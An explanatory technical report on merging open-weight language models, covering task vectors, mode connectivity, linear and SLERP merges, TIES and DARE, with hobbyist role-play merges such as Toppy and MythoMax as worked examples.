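# Merging open-weight language models to blend their personalities

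## What a merge is and which models can be merged

Model merging combines the stored numbers (weights) of several trained neural networks into one network, usually without further training. Researchers use it to combine skills, such as medical knowledge and general conversation, while hobbyists mostly use it to shape a model's personality. They take language models that anyone can download, which differ in writing style and in how readily they refuse requests, and merge them in the hope of getting one model with the traits they like.

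Toppy M 7B is a typical case. Its maker, who publishes as Undi95, combined five models, according to the catalogue of the hosting service OpenRouter. Two are general assistants: Nous-Capybara-7B, from Nous Research, and Zephyr-7B-beta, from a team at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Of the other three, AshhLimaRP-Mistral-7B draws on role-play writing, another on chats with invented characters mixed with ordinary chatbot conversations, and the last on the Marquis de Sade's novel *The 120 Days of Sodom*. The catalogue describes the merged model as "wild" and tags it "uncensored". Records of such merges can be inconsistent. Rickard's undated blog post *Model Merge (Frankenmerge)* also includes the assistant model OpenChat among Toppy's parents.

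### What goes into a merge

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers that represent the text so far, transforms them using the model's weights, and passes them on. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Toppy has about seven billion of them, which is what the "7B" in its name means. Most weights are in large rectangular tables (matrices), each named for its layer and function. A checkpoint is a saved file of all these weights. People upload and download checkpoints, and merging software reads and writes them.

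Most hobbyists fine-tune a model rather than train one from scratch. They start from an existing checkpoint, the base model, and train it a little further on text they choose. In this report, a parent is any fine-tuned model that goes into a merge. Toppy's five listed parents all go back to Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the base and trains, for each chosen weight matrix W₀, two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape as W₀. The adapted layer uses W = W₀ + BA. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows tall, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers. On OpenAI's GPT-3, this cut the file saved for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hobbyists call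 such a file an adapter. Anyone who has the base can multiply out BA and add it to W₀ to get a full checkpoint that can be merged like any other. Two of Toppy's parents have "LoRA" or "qlora" (a variant that compresses the frozen base to save memory) in their names.

People who merge models for character look for three kinds of parent. An instruct model has been trained to follow instructions as an assistant, and usually to refuse harmful requests. They want it for its competence in answering what the user asked and keeping track of long directions. A role-play model, fine-tuned on fiction and character dialogue, supplies the voice. An uncensored model, which someone has fine-tuned or edited to refuse less, is included so that the merge will write the crime in a crime story, for example. These kinds overlap. None of Toppy's listed parents has "uncensored" in its name, yet the blend carries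 the tag, and a base model may itself be an instruct model. People can also merge for a narrower purpose. According to OpenRouter's catalogue, the maker of MythoMist 7B, a merge that has Toppy among its parents, wanted to get rid of "ministrations" and other words that recur in role-play text from ChatGPT.

What the merger hopes to blend is whatever each fine-tuning run changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) gave this a precise form in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The task vector is then

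τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

which is one number per weight, recording how far fine-tuning moved it and in which direction. Adding λτ to the base gives a model that has moved part of the way (λ below 1), exactly as far as the fine-tune (λ = 1), or further. The multiplier λ is a merge weight. For a LoRA parent, BA already is the task vector of the matrices it adapts.

Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base is the same as adding half of each model's task vector to that base. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the base, 0.26 in a role-play fine-tune and 0.17 in an instruct fine-tune, the task vectors' values for that weight are +0.06 and −0.03. Adding half of each to the base value gives 0.215, which is also the average of 0.26 and 0.17.

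### Why parents need a common base

This arithmetic pairs each number in one checkpoint with the number at the same place in another. The parent models must therefore share an architecture, with the same number of layers, the same matrix sizes and the same arrangement inside each layer. OpenRouter's catalogue lists a 34-billion-parameter Capybara among the parents of the 7-billion-parameter MythoMist. Weights from models of such different sizes can't be averaged, so the parent is more likely to be the smaller Capybara.

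Two models need more than a shared architecture to be merged, because the units inside a layer, meaning the individual values it computes, have no natural order. As Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) explain in *Git Re-Basin*, swapping any two units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network that computes exactly the same thing. By their count, a small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings.

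A toy network shows how averaging two working models can produce a broken one. The network takes two positive numbers, x and y, and outputs x − y. In version A, the first hidden unit copies x, the second copies y, and the output weights are +1 and −1. Version B swaps the hidden units, so the first copies y, the second copies x, and the output weights are −1 and +1. Both versions are correct for every input. But if their weights are averaged, each hidden unit computes (x + y)/2, both output weights become 0, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Two large models trained separately from random weights have much the same mismatch in every layer.

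Fine-tunes of one base escape the problem because the base has already settled which unit does what. Researchers test for this by walking in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the loss, a score of how wrong the model's predictions are, at points along the way. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends:

max over α of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)], with α running from 0 to 1.

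If the barrier is about zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and the blends on the line between them work about as well as the original two.

The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), who studied image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of a network from identical random weights and varied only the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. For every network except the smallest, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. When they instead trained a single network before splitting it in two, this rise in error disappeared if they split a small network (ResNet-20) after 3% of training and a larger one (ResNet-50) after 20%. Except in the smallest network, the copies therefore needed to share some training as well as their starting weights.

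Fine-tunes of the same model share that stretch of training because they start from the same pre-trained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) fine-tuned an image model that had been pre-trained on everyday photographs, using new material that ranged from drawings to chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two fine-tunes of the same model, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights. The fine-tunes were also closer together in weight space. On one set of photographs, two of them were about 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two models trained from random weights.

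Averaging fine-tunes soon became an established method. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one image model 72 times with different training settings. The average of all 72 scored 79.97% on the ImageNet test, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. A "greedy soup", which adds models in order of accuracy and keeps each one only if the averaged model does not get worse, reached 81.03%. With a larger model, the same method set an ImageNet record of 90.94%, and the result took no more computation to run than a single network. These fine-tunes were all made for one task by one team, which makes them a much easier case than a hobbyist's mix of a de Sade adapter and a polite assistant.

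The 2026 literature has kept the rule. Song and Zheng (2026), in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, treat a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important condition for a merge, and they give a bound that helps explain it:

L(average) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K is the upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents. Doubling that distance quadruples the worst-case damage, so parents that stay close to their base model are safer to merge. They say it is still an open question why the low-loss region around a large language model is wide enough to hold such varied fine-tunes.

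Another way to make two networks mergeable is to reorder the units of one until they match the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for independently trained image classifiers and, in one case, removed the loss barrier entirely. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists shared early training and aligned units as the two routes to merging. Hobbyists have not widely adopted alignment, however, and *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that established merging methods largely assume a common backbone.

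Models fine-tuned from the same base can be merged, but the result may not be good. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reported that fine-tunes of one language model can settle in a few separate low-loss regions, and that reordering units did not show these regions to be equivalent. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public fine-tunes for each of four bases and merged random selections. With the simplest method of combining task vectors, only 49% of two-parent merges beat the base on standard benchmarks. Merges of six or more models always did, but the average gain never went much above one percentage point. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so a merge could completely change a model's tone without changing its scores.

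Some fine-tunes also survive merging better than others. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Will it Merge?* They gave a model 1,931 factual questions, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the 824 it got wrong, and kept the 639 adapters that corrected their answer. Then they merged each adapter with random groups of the others and checked whether the merged model still gave the corrected answer. The size of the weight change predicted almost nothing about whether a correction survived. Corrections survived better when the base model had been closer to the right answer before training, and adapters that merged well did so regardless of which others they were merged with. If the same holds for style, a style the base model can nearly produce already should survive a merge better than one that is foreign to it. This is a guess, because the experiments covered facts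 and, in a further set, 81 language tasks, but not character.

### How hobbyists took to merging

Merging appealed to people mostly because it was cheap. Fine-tuning a large model requires training data and expensive graphics processors, whereas merging is arithmetic on files. Rickard describes the practice as "cheap, dirty, and takes a lot of trial and error" and says it is done more by hackers than by researchers or big companies. People who made image-generation models were already merging them, for example by mixing 30% of a photorealistic model with 70% of a cartoon one.

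The usual tool for merging language models is mergekit, which Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe in *Arcee's MergeKit*. The user writes a short text file, the recipe, that lists the parent models, the merge method and its settings. The program matches the parents' matrices by name and combines them, loading only those it needs for each step, so a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor can merge large models. Because a recipe is only a few lines long, people publish it with the model, and others copy it and swap the parents. By 2024 people had made thousands of merges with mergekit. Well-known role-play merges include MythoMax, Mag Mell and Goliath 120B, which stacks layers from two models instead of averaging their weights.

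People are still merging models. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on saving and splicing training checkpoints, uses mergekit's recipe format because so many people already use it. On Hugging Face, the card for Slimaki-Tavern-24B-v1.3, whose code carries a 2025 copyright line, describes an uncensored role-play merge made with mergekit and warns of violent and graphic erotic output. Its maker combined two 24-billion-parameter models and then merged the result with a third, using a custom method. The method compares each weight in the incoming model with the same weight in the current one, and replaces the current value only where the difference is unusually large for that weight's matrix. The maker puts the incoming model's share at about 12.5%.

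The second stage uses a supposedly different measure of importance, which multiplies each gap by a similarity score. The attached code computes one score per matrix, so it raises every gap and the cut-off by the same factor, and the rule picks the same weights as before.

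## Averaging two models: linear and SLERP merges

The simplest way to merge two parents, A and B, is to average their checkpoints number by number. A linear merge does this with the formula

θ = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

where t is B's share. At t = 0 the result is A, at t = 1 it is B, and at t = 0.5 both count equally. If the parents have a common base, their two shares of it add up to one whole base, which leaves

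θ = θ_base + (1 − t)τ_A + tτ_B

At t = 0.5 this is the familiar θ_base + 0.5τ_A + 0.5τ_B, which halves each parent's change.

Suppose role-play training raised a weight in one parent by 0.06. If the other parent left that weight unchanged, an equal merge raises it by 0.03. If the other parent also raised it by 0.06, the merge keeps the whole change. If the other parent lowered it by 0.06, the changes cancel and the weight returns to its value in the base model. tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) describes such a weight as driven toward zero, but only the change goes to zero. An equal merge therefore preserves changes the parents share and dilutes changes found in only one of them.

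Half of a task vector doesn't necessarily produce half of a behaviour, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Half of a role-play parent's changes might give most of its voice or hardly any of it, so people usually try several values of t. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) reports merging a language model with a version of it trained to handle images, in the ratios 25–75, 50–50 and 75–25. The merges that favoured the original model almost always answered in the right language but did worse on image tasks, and no ratio was clearly best.

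### What SLERP changes

That experiment also tried a second formula, spherical linear interpolation or SLERP, and the ratio made the same difference there. SLERP treats each parent's copy of a weight matrix as one long list of numbers, which is to say an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. A linear merge moves in a straight line from the tip of one arrow to the tip of the other, whereas SLERP swings round from one to the other along an arc. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), on a model that ranks search results, gives the usual form:

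θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

Ω is the angle between the arrows. Its cosine, called the cosine similarity, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

People say they use SLERP because it preserves the arrow's length. The plain average of two arrows of length 1 at right angles has a length of only 0.71, because the straight line between their tips passes inside the circle of radius 1. SLERP multiplies each arrow by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the result has length 1. The computing provider Spheron claims in its guide to merging that the shortening makes a linear merge feel "muted" compared with its parents.

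SLERP dates from 1985, when it was developed to rotate objects smoothly in animation. Each rotation was represented by an arrow of length 1, so a shorter arrow would have been an error. Language model weights have no required length, so whether length matters for them has to be shown separately. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) justifies SLERP more narrowly, because two sets of weights that point in nearly opposite directions have an average close to zero. That is a real danger, but fine-tunes of one base model point in nearly the same direction.

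### Why the two merges are usually almost the same

Consider two matrices with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. The angle between them is about 1.8 degrees. At t = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each parent by

sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω = 1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)) ≈ 0.50006

while the linear merge multiplies each by 0.5. Since both parents get the same multiplier, the SLERP result is just the linear result with every number made 0.0125% larger. Many people save merges in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Rounding a weight for storage can therefore move it much further than the change of formula does.

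Other values of t don't produce new blends either. At this angle, SLERP with t = 0.25 gives the same mixture as a linear merge with t = 0.25002, again very slightly enlarged. More generally, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that SLERP and a linear average rescaled to constant length reach exactly the same directions but move along the arc at different speeds. The two methods gave nearly identical results in the paper's experiments, which blended search queries, not model weights.

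Fine-tunes of one base are often at least this similar because most of each matrix is the base. If two task vectors are at right angles to the base and to each other, each must be about 2.2% as long as the base before the parents' cosine similarity drops to 0.9995. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two Gemma fine-tunes, and the linear and SLERP merges scored within half a point of each other. They measured the fine-tunes' similarity to the base as above 0.99987 in every layer. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the parents' similarity to each other was about 0.9997.

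At that similarity, Arcee's *mergekit* makes a linear merge instead of using the spherical formula. Choudhary and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.9995, above which mergekit treats the two arrows as parallel. This avoids dividing by sin Ω when it is close to zero. A SLERP function that the programmer dvschultz posted on GitHub has the same default cut-off, with a comment advising users not to change it. The short description of SLERP in mergekit's README leaves out the fallback, so someone who writes "slerp" in a recipe can get a linear merge without knowing it.

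SLERP also cannot undo the dilution described at the start of this section. At a similarity of 0.9995, it adds 0.50006 of each parent's task vector to the base, compared with 0.5 in a linear merge. If a half-and-half merge sounds muted, the more likely cause is the loss of half of each parent's fine-tuning, and SLERP removes almost exactly as much.

### Whether SLERP makes better merges

Hobbyists have still long preferred SLERP. *Mearge LLMs with mergekit*, ssawant's repost of a mergekit tutorial, calls it "currently the most popular merging method", and Spheron treats it as the default for two models. Goddard and colleagues argue that its success shows that two models are often connected by a curved path with a lower loss barrier than the straight one. This is hard to reconcile with such small angles. At 1.8 degrees, the arc stays within about 0.4% of the distance between the parents from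 the straight line, so a bump in the loss would have to be extremely narrow for one path to hit it and the other to miss it.

Their own measurements show little difference. They merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using both formulas:

| Test | Linear | SLERP |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical licensing exam) | 39.10 | 39.20 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 36.65 | 36.91 |
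| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 75.60 | 75.60 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 46.76 | 46.84 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 58.66 | 58.67 |
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 48.44 | 47.97 |

Goddard and colleagues write that SLERP appears to do best in medicine, but it beats the linear merge there by at most 0.26 points. The largest gap in the table is on MMLU, where the linear merge scores higher.

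The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *SimMerge* (2026). Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter fine-tunes in equal shares. A linear merge was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88, and TIES, a method for combining task vectors, for 56. On multilingual tasks, linear merges averaged 0.44 and SLERP merges 0.38, while on tasks that involve looking up information, SLERP averaged 0.25 and linear 0.21. The wins also followed a pattern, since a small network that compared the parents before merging could usually predict the best method for pairs it hadn't seen.

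Neither chance alone nor an angle of 1.8 degrees explains results like these. Bolton and colleagues scale each merged matrix to the average of its parents' lengths, so when the parents are mixed equally, their SLERP can differ noticeably from a linear merge only if the angle between the parents is wide or their lengths are quite different. Their fine-tunes may have moved further from the base than a typical hobbyist's do. Even so, SLERP lost to the linear merge slightly more often than it won, so these results don't support making it the default.

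SLERP can differ more from linear merging when it is applied to the task vectors alone, because the shared base makes the full models look similar. If two task vectors are at right angles, an equal SLERP merge includes each at 0.71 of its strength, compared with 0.5 in a linear merge. The current version of Arcee's *mergekit* offers this method as NuSLERP. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) defines SLERP this way and compares it with linear merging for teaching Llama 3 8B Bulgarian. SLERP scored 51.88 in Bulgarian and 66.80 in English, while linear merging scored 51.98 and 66.65. The models' loss on held-out text was the same to three decimal places in both languages. A wide angle between the task vectors should have changed the loss, but they probably pointed in similar directions because all the parents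 were trained on parts of the same data mix. The task vectors of a role-play parent and an instruct parent could be much further apart.

A convincing test of SLERP for character merges would therefore report the angle between the parents for each matrix and include pairs with wide angles. It would compare the SLERP merge with a linear merge and with a third version that leaves the base unchanged and raises both merge weights. If the third version did as well as SLERP, the benefit would come from the larger weights and not from following an arc. To test tone, readers would have to judge many replies from each merge without knowing which merge wrote them, and the difference between merges would have to exceed the difference between two batches from the same merge. The experiments above tested knowledge and skills, not tone.

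SLERP is also limited in practice because its basic formula takes only two models. To include more, *Querit-Reranker* merges the first two checkpoints and then adds the others one at a time. For three models with equal shares, t is 1/2 in the first step and 1/3 in the second. Bolton and colleagues point out that the order can change the result, unlike in a linear merge.

### Different ratios for different parts

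So far t has been one number for the whole model, but a recipe can also vary it by layer and by type of matrix. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention matrices let the model use earlier words in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices then process the numbers for each word separately. Varying t may help if one parent is better at one of these jobs, or at one depth, because the merge can take more from that parent there.

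ABX-AI's *Infinite-Laymons-7B* is a SLERP merge that does both. Its card describes a model for storytelling and role-play with "less alignment", meaning less of the training that makes a model keep to its developer's rules. It merges two 32-layer models, LemonadeRP-4.5.3 and Infinitely-Laydiculous-7B. The recipe lists the second as "base_model", which in a mergekit SLERP recipe means the parent that the merge returns at t = 0, not a common ancestor, so t is LemonadeRP's share.

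The recipe has five values of t for attention and five for the MLP, which mergekit spreads evenly over the 32 layers:

| Position in the model | LemonadeRP's share of attention | LemonadeRP's share of the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A quarter of the way up | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Halfway | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Last layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For layers in between, mergekit interpolates linearly, so halfway between the first two rows both shares are 0.5. It blends everything outside attention and the MLP, such as the table that turns words into numbers, in equal shares.

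The two columns add up to 1 in every row, so wherever LemonadeRP supplies most of the attention weights, the other parent supplies most of the MLP weights. Averaged over all layers, LemonadeRP's share is about 0.43 for attention and 0.57 for the MLP, so the merge is close to half and half overall, despite its complicated recipe.

The card doesn't explain the zigzag, which may simply follow the examples people learn from. PremAI's *Model Merging* gives a SLERP recipe of the same form for two quite different models, with 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for attention, the mirror image for the MLP, and 0.5 for the rest. ABX-AI's numbers look like a milder version of this pattern. The card reports no comparison with a plain 0.5 merge, so it is unclear whether the zigzag improves the storytelling.

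These lists of values, which hobbyists call gradients, go back to a script by Gryphe, a maker of role-play merges. Arcee credits the script as the inspiration for the feature in mergekit. The script's instructions, *BlockMerge Gradient*, include a merge of StableBeluga-7B and Nous-Hermes-Llama2-7b with the values 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. Hermes makes up 90% of the first layer, and its share falls to zero a third of the way up the layers. Averaged over all layers, its share is only about 15%, nearly all of it near the input. The instructions also warn against merging Llama 1 with Llama 2, because the script will run but the output is "a garbled mess", as one would expect from models without a common base.

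### MythoMax and its theory

Gryphe took the idea furthest in MythoMax-L2-13B, which merges Huginn with MythoLogic-L2, itself a merge. Rickard traces the blend back to Hermes, Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn. Gryphe writes in *MythoMax-L2-13b* that each of the model's 363 tensors (blocks of weights) has its own ratio. That count matches Llama 2 13B, which has nine tensors in each of its 40 layers and three outside them.

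Gryphe's theory is that the tensors in a layer have different functions, so a merge can use one parent to process the prompt and the other to generate the reply. Gryphe chose MythoLogic for the input because of its "robust understanding" and Huginn for the output because its writing was better. Gryphe reports that the merge excels at both, "confirming my theory". MythoMax also differs from MythoMix, an earlier merge of the same parents, in having more of Huginn in the single tensors at the front and end of the model. Gryphe says this made it more coherent.

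The model card documents only the recipe. Its other claims are the maker's impressions, since it includes no scores, sample replies or comparisons with other ways of mixing the same parents. The maker promises more details later. The change from MythoMix also fits the theory poorly, because it added more of the parent used for writing at the front of the model, where the theory seems to call for the parent used for understanding.

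Many people have used MythoMax, and its Hugging Face page still showed more than 2,000 monthly downloads after Gryphe added a farewell to the model card. This popularity suggests that users liked the model, but it can't show that the 363 ratios helped, because users were comparing MythoMax with other models, not with a plain average of MythoLogic and Huginn.

A controlled test would be easy to run, because Gryphe published the script and the templates. It would need three merges of the same two parents: the original, one with the parents' roles swapped, and one with a single ratio throughout that gives each parent the same overall share as in the original. If the theory is right, the swapped version should follow prompts less well and write worse. If readers couldn't tell the three apart, the original's strengths would be due to the choice of parents.

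## Combining task vectors: task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

In a linear or SLERP merge the parents compete for a fixed total, so giving more to the role-play model takes something away from the instruct model. Task arithmetic removes that limit. It adds each parent's task vector to the base with its own merge weight:

θ = θ_base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … = θ_base + Σ αᵢτᵢ

If the merge weights add up to 1, the result is an ordinary linear merge. If every merge weight is 1, the merged model receives each parent's changes in full. TIES and DARE edit the task vectors before adding them, to try to reduce interference between the parents' changes.

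A model with four weights is enough to compare the methods. Suppose role-play training changed the weights by (0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 0) and instruct training changed them by (−0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The two task vectors differ most on the first weight, which role-play training raised by 0.8 and instruct training lowered by 0.5. The plain average of the vectors is (0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.05), so the first weight ends up close to its value in the base model.

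### Adding, scaling and subtracting

Adding both toy vectors in full gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1), twice the average. Larger merge weights therefore fix dilution but not interference, the loss of one parent's behaviour because another parent changes the same weights differently. The disputed weight still moves by only 0.3, although role-play training moved it by 0.8.

A merge weight above 1 moves the model further from the base than the fine-tune did. At 1.5, the role-play vector becomes (1.2, −0.15, 0.6, 0), which may exaggerate the role-play voice. Nobody trained the resulting model, so the maker has to test whether it still writes sensibly. A negative merge weight subtracts what a parent learned. To remove a habit, a maker can fine-tune a model to have more of it and then subtract the resulting task vector from the base.

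Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on toxicity, a trait quite close to tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments. A classifier then judged 57% of its output toxic, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Subtracting the task vector from the original cut this to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect came from the task vector's direction. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of the output toxic.

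The researchers tested addition on eight image-classification tasks. Models that combined two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tunes, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. They also tried models fine-tuned by other people, as hobbyists do. For each of four language tasks, they added the task vector from each of 427 compatible Hugging Face checkpoints to their own fine-tune, one at a time, and kept the best result. This raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

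Addition worked well in the image experiments partly because task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly moved the model along another. The exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as reading digits. The toy vectors are a harder case because their cosine similarity is −0.52, so adding one partly undoes the other.

Ilharco and colleagues chose their merge weights by scoring candidates on held-out data, which is easy for classification or toxicity because a program can count the results. Researchers later applied the same arithmetic to the Big Five personality traits, but a hobbyist who wants a warmer narrator usually has to pick the merge weights by reading the output.

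### TIES: the larger change wins

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", dates from 2023 and deals directly with weights that the parents pull in opposite directions. It has three steps, shown here on the toy vectors:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top half leaves (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0) for role-play and (−0.5, 0.6, 0, 0) for instruct.
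2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes and see whether the total is positive or negative. For the disputed weight the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the elected sign is positive. The next two totals are positive as well.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros. The result is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0).

The maker can then multiply the result by an overall strength, λ, before adding it to the base.

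The parents changed the first weight in opposite directions, so averaging nearly cancelled their changes, whereas TIES keeps only the role-play parent's change because it is larger. For the same reason, TIES keeps only the instruct parent's change to the second weight. Trimming matters even when both parents change a weight in the same direction. Both raised the third weight, but TIES trimmed away the instruct parent's 0.2, so the merge uses the role-play parent's full 0.4 instead of the average of 0.3.

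With two parents, TIES always elects the sign of the larger change, however small the difference. If the instruct parent had lowered the disputed weight by 0.81, the merge would also have lowered it by 0.81 instead of raising it by 0.8. With more parents, several small changes can together outweigh a large one. If two instruct-like parents each lowered the weight by 0.5, they would outweigh the role-play parent's increase of 0.8, and the merged weight would fall by 0.5. Adding a second assistant model to a TIES recipe can therefore weaken the role-play voice even if the role-play parent's merge weight stays the same.

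NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* explains the TIES rule as favouring the models that "cared" more about a weight. This assumes that larger changes are more important, which is doubtful. In Rahamim and colleagues' experiments on corrected facts, the size of a fine-tune's change barely predicted whether the correction survived merging.

Opposite signs aren't always harmful. Two unrelated task vectors will have opposite signs at roughly half their weights by chance, even if the vectors are at right angles and barely affect each other overall. TIES discards the smaller change in each opposite-sign pair that survives trimming. This removes some real interference, but it may also remove changes that contribute to a parent's behaviour.

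TIES also changes the base model more than averaging does. In the toy example, the TIES vector has a length of 1.08, compared with 0.42 for the average, 0.90 for the role-play vector and 0.81 for the instruct vector. If a TIES merge has more character than an average of the same parents, that may simply be because it is further from the base. Comparing the two merges with their vectors scaled to the same length would test this.

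### DARE: dropping changes at random

DARE (drop and rescale), described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), also deletes changes, but it picks them at random. It sets a share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, it deletes nine in ten changes and makes the rest ten times as large.

The multiplication keeps the expected result the same. Suppose fine-tuning changes one of a layer's outputs by Δh, which is a sum of many small contributions. After DARE, each contribution survives with probability 1 − p and is 1/(1 − p) times as large, so the expected change is

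(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) × Δh = Δh

Yu and colleagues found that DARE could drop 90% of the changes, and 99% in some models, with little effect on test scores. Without the multiplication, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably lowered scores. Larger models tolerated a higher drop rate p. DARE stopped working on models whose developers had continued pre-training, which soon changed weights by around 0.03. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed them by less than 0.002.

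The expected value can't explain that failure, since the formula holds for changes of any size. The explanation probably lies in the random error around it. If the contributions to Δh are c₁, c₂ and so on, the error has a standard deviation of

√(p/(1 − p)) × √(c₁² + c₂² + …)

With 4,096 equal contributions, this error is about 5% of Δh at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. Wider layers have more contributions, so more of the error can cancel, which would help larger models. But the error also grows in proportion to the changes, so changes fifteen times as large add fifteen times as much noise to the network, while its base weights are no larger.

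DARE thins out task vectors in the hope that they will collide less often when merged. It can be used before ordinary task arithmetic or before the sign election of TIES. The second combination, called DARE-TIES, skips TIES's trimming by size. The table shows both versions applied to the toy vectors, with p = 0.5 and merge weights of 0.5. In draw A, DARE randomly keeps the first and third role-play changes and the first and second instruct changes. In draw B, it keeps the second and fourth role-play changes and the first and third instruct changes.

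| Method | Change to the four weights |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.05) |
| Sum, both merge weights 1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1) |
| TIES, top half | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| DARE, draw A | (0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| DARE-TIES, draw A | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| DARE or DARE-TIES, draw B | (−0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0) |

Draw A happens to keep the same changes as TIES, so DARE-TIES gives the same result. In draw B, the disputed weight takes the instruct parent's change. Over many draws, DARE alone changes the disputed weight by an average of 0.15, the same as the plain average, because it drops changes at random without favouring either parent. DARE-TIES gives an average of 0.275. It uses the role-play parent's change in half the draws and the instruct parent's in a quarter. In the remaining quarter, neither change survives.

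Because DARE uses randomness, running the same recipe twice can produce two slightly different models unless the maker fixes the seed of the random number generator.

### What later comparisons found

The papers introducing TIES and DARE both reported good results. Using DARE, Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with maths and code models, and reported improvements of 3.18% on maths problems and 19.57% on a coding test over the parent models. One of their DARE merges led a public leaderboard of 7-billion-parameter models. They also noted that plain averaging could already perform satisfactorily on language models of this kind. Hitit and colleagues point out that the early evidence for merging methods in general came mostly from moderate-sized models such as BERT and T5.

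Hobbyists quickly tried DARE and were not always impressed. In the Hugging Face discussion *DARE method*, one participant thought it needed less fiddling with settings than TIES but gave the same results.

Goddard and colleagues also tried both methods on Meditron and the chat version of Llama 2. TIES matched the linear merge on one of six tests and scored lower on the other five. DARE-TIES scored lowest of the four methods on all six tests, and below the chat parent on five. On MMLU, the linear merge scored 48.44, TIES 45.03 and DARE-TIES 41.17. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but on the medical licensing exam DARE-TIES scored 36.37 and Meditron 38.40. These results come from one pair of parent models, and the researchers don't report the drop rate, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

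Hitit and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using random selections of public fine-tunes. It covers task arithmetic and TIES but not DARE. Each cell in the table gives the share of merges whose average score across sixteen benchmarks beat the base model's, followed by the average gain or loss.

| Number of parents | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 |
| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 |
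| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 |

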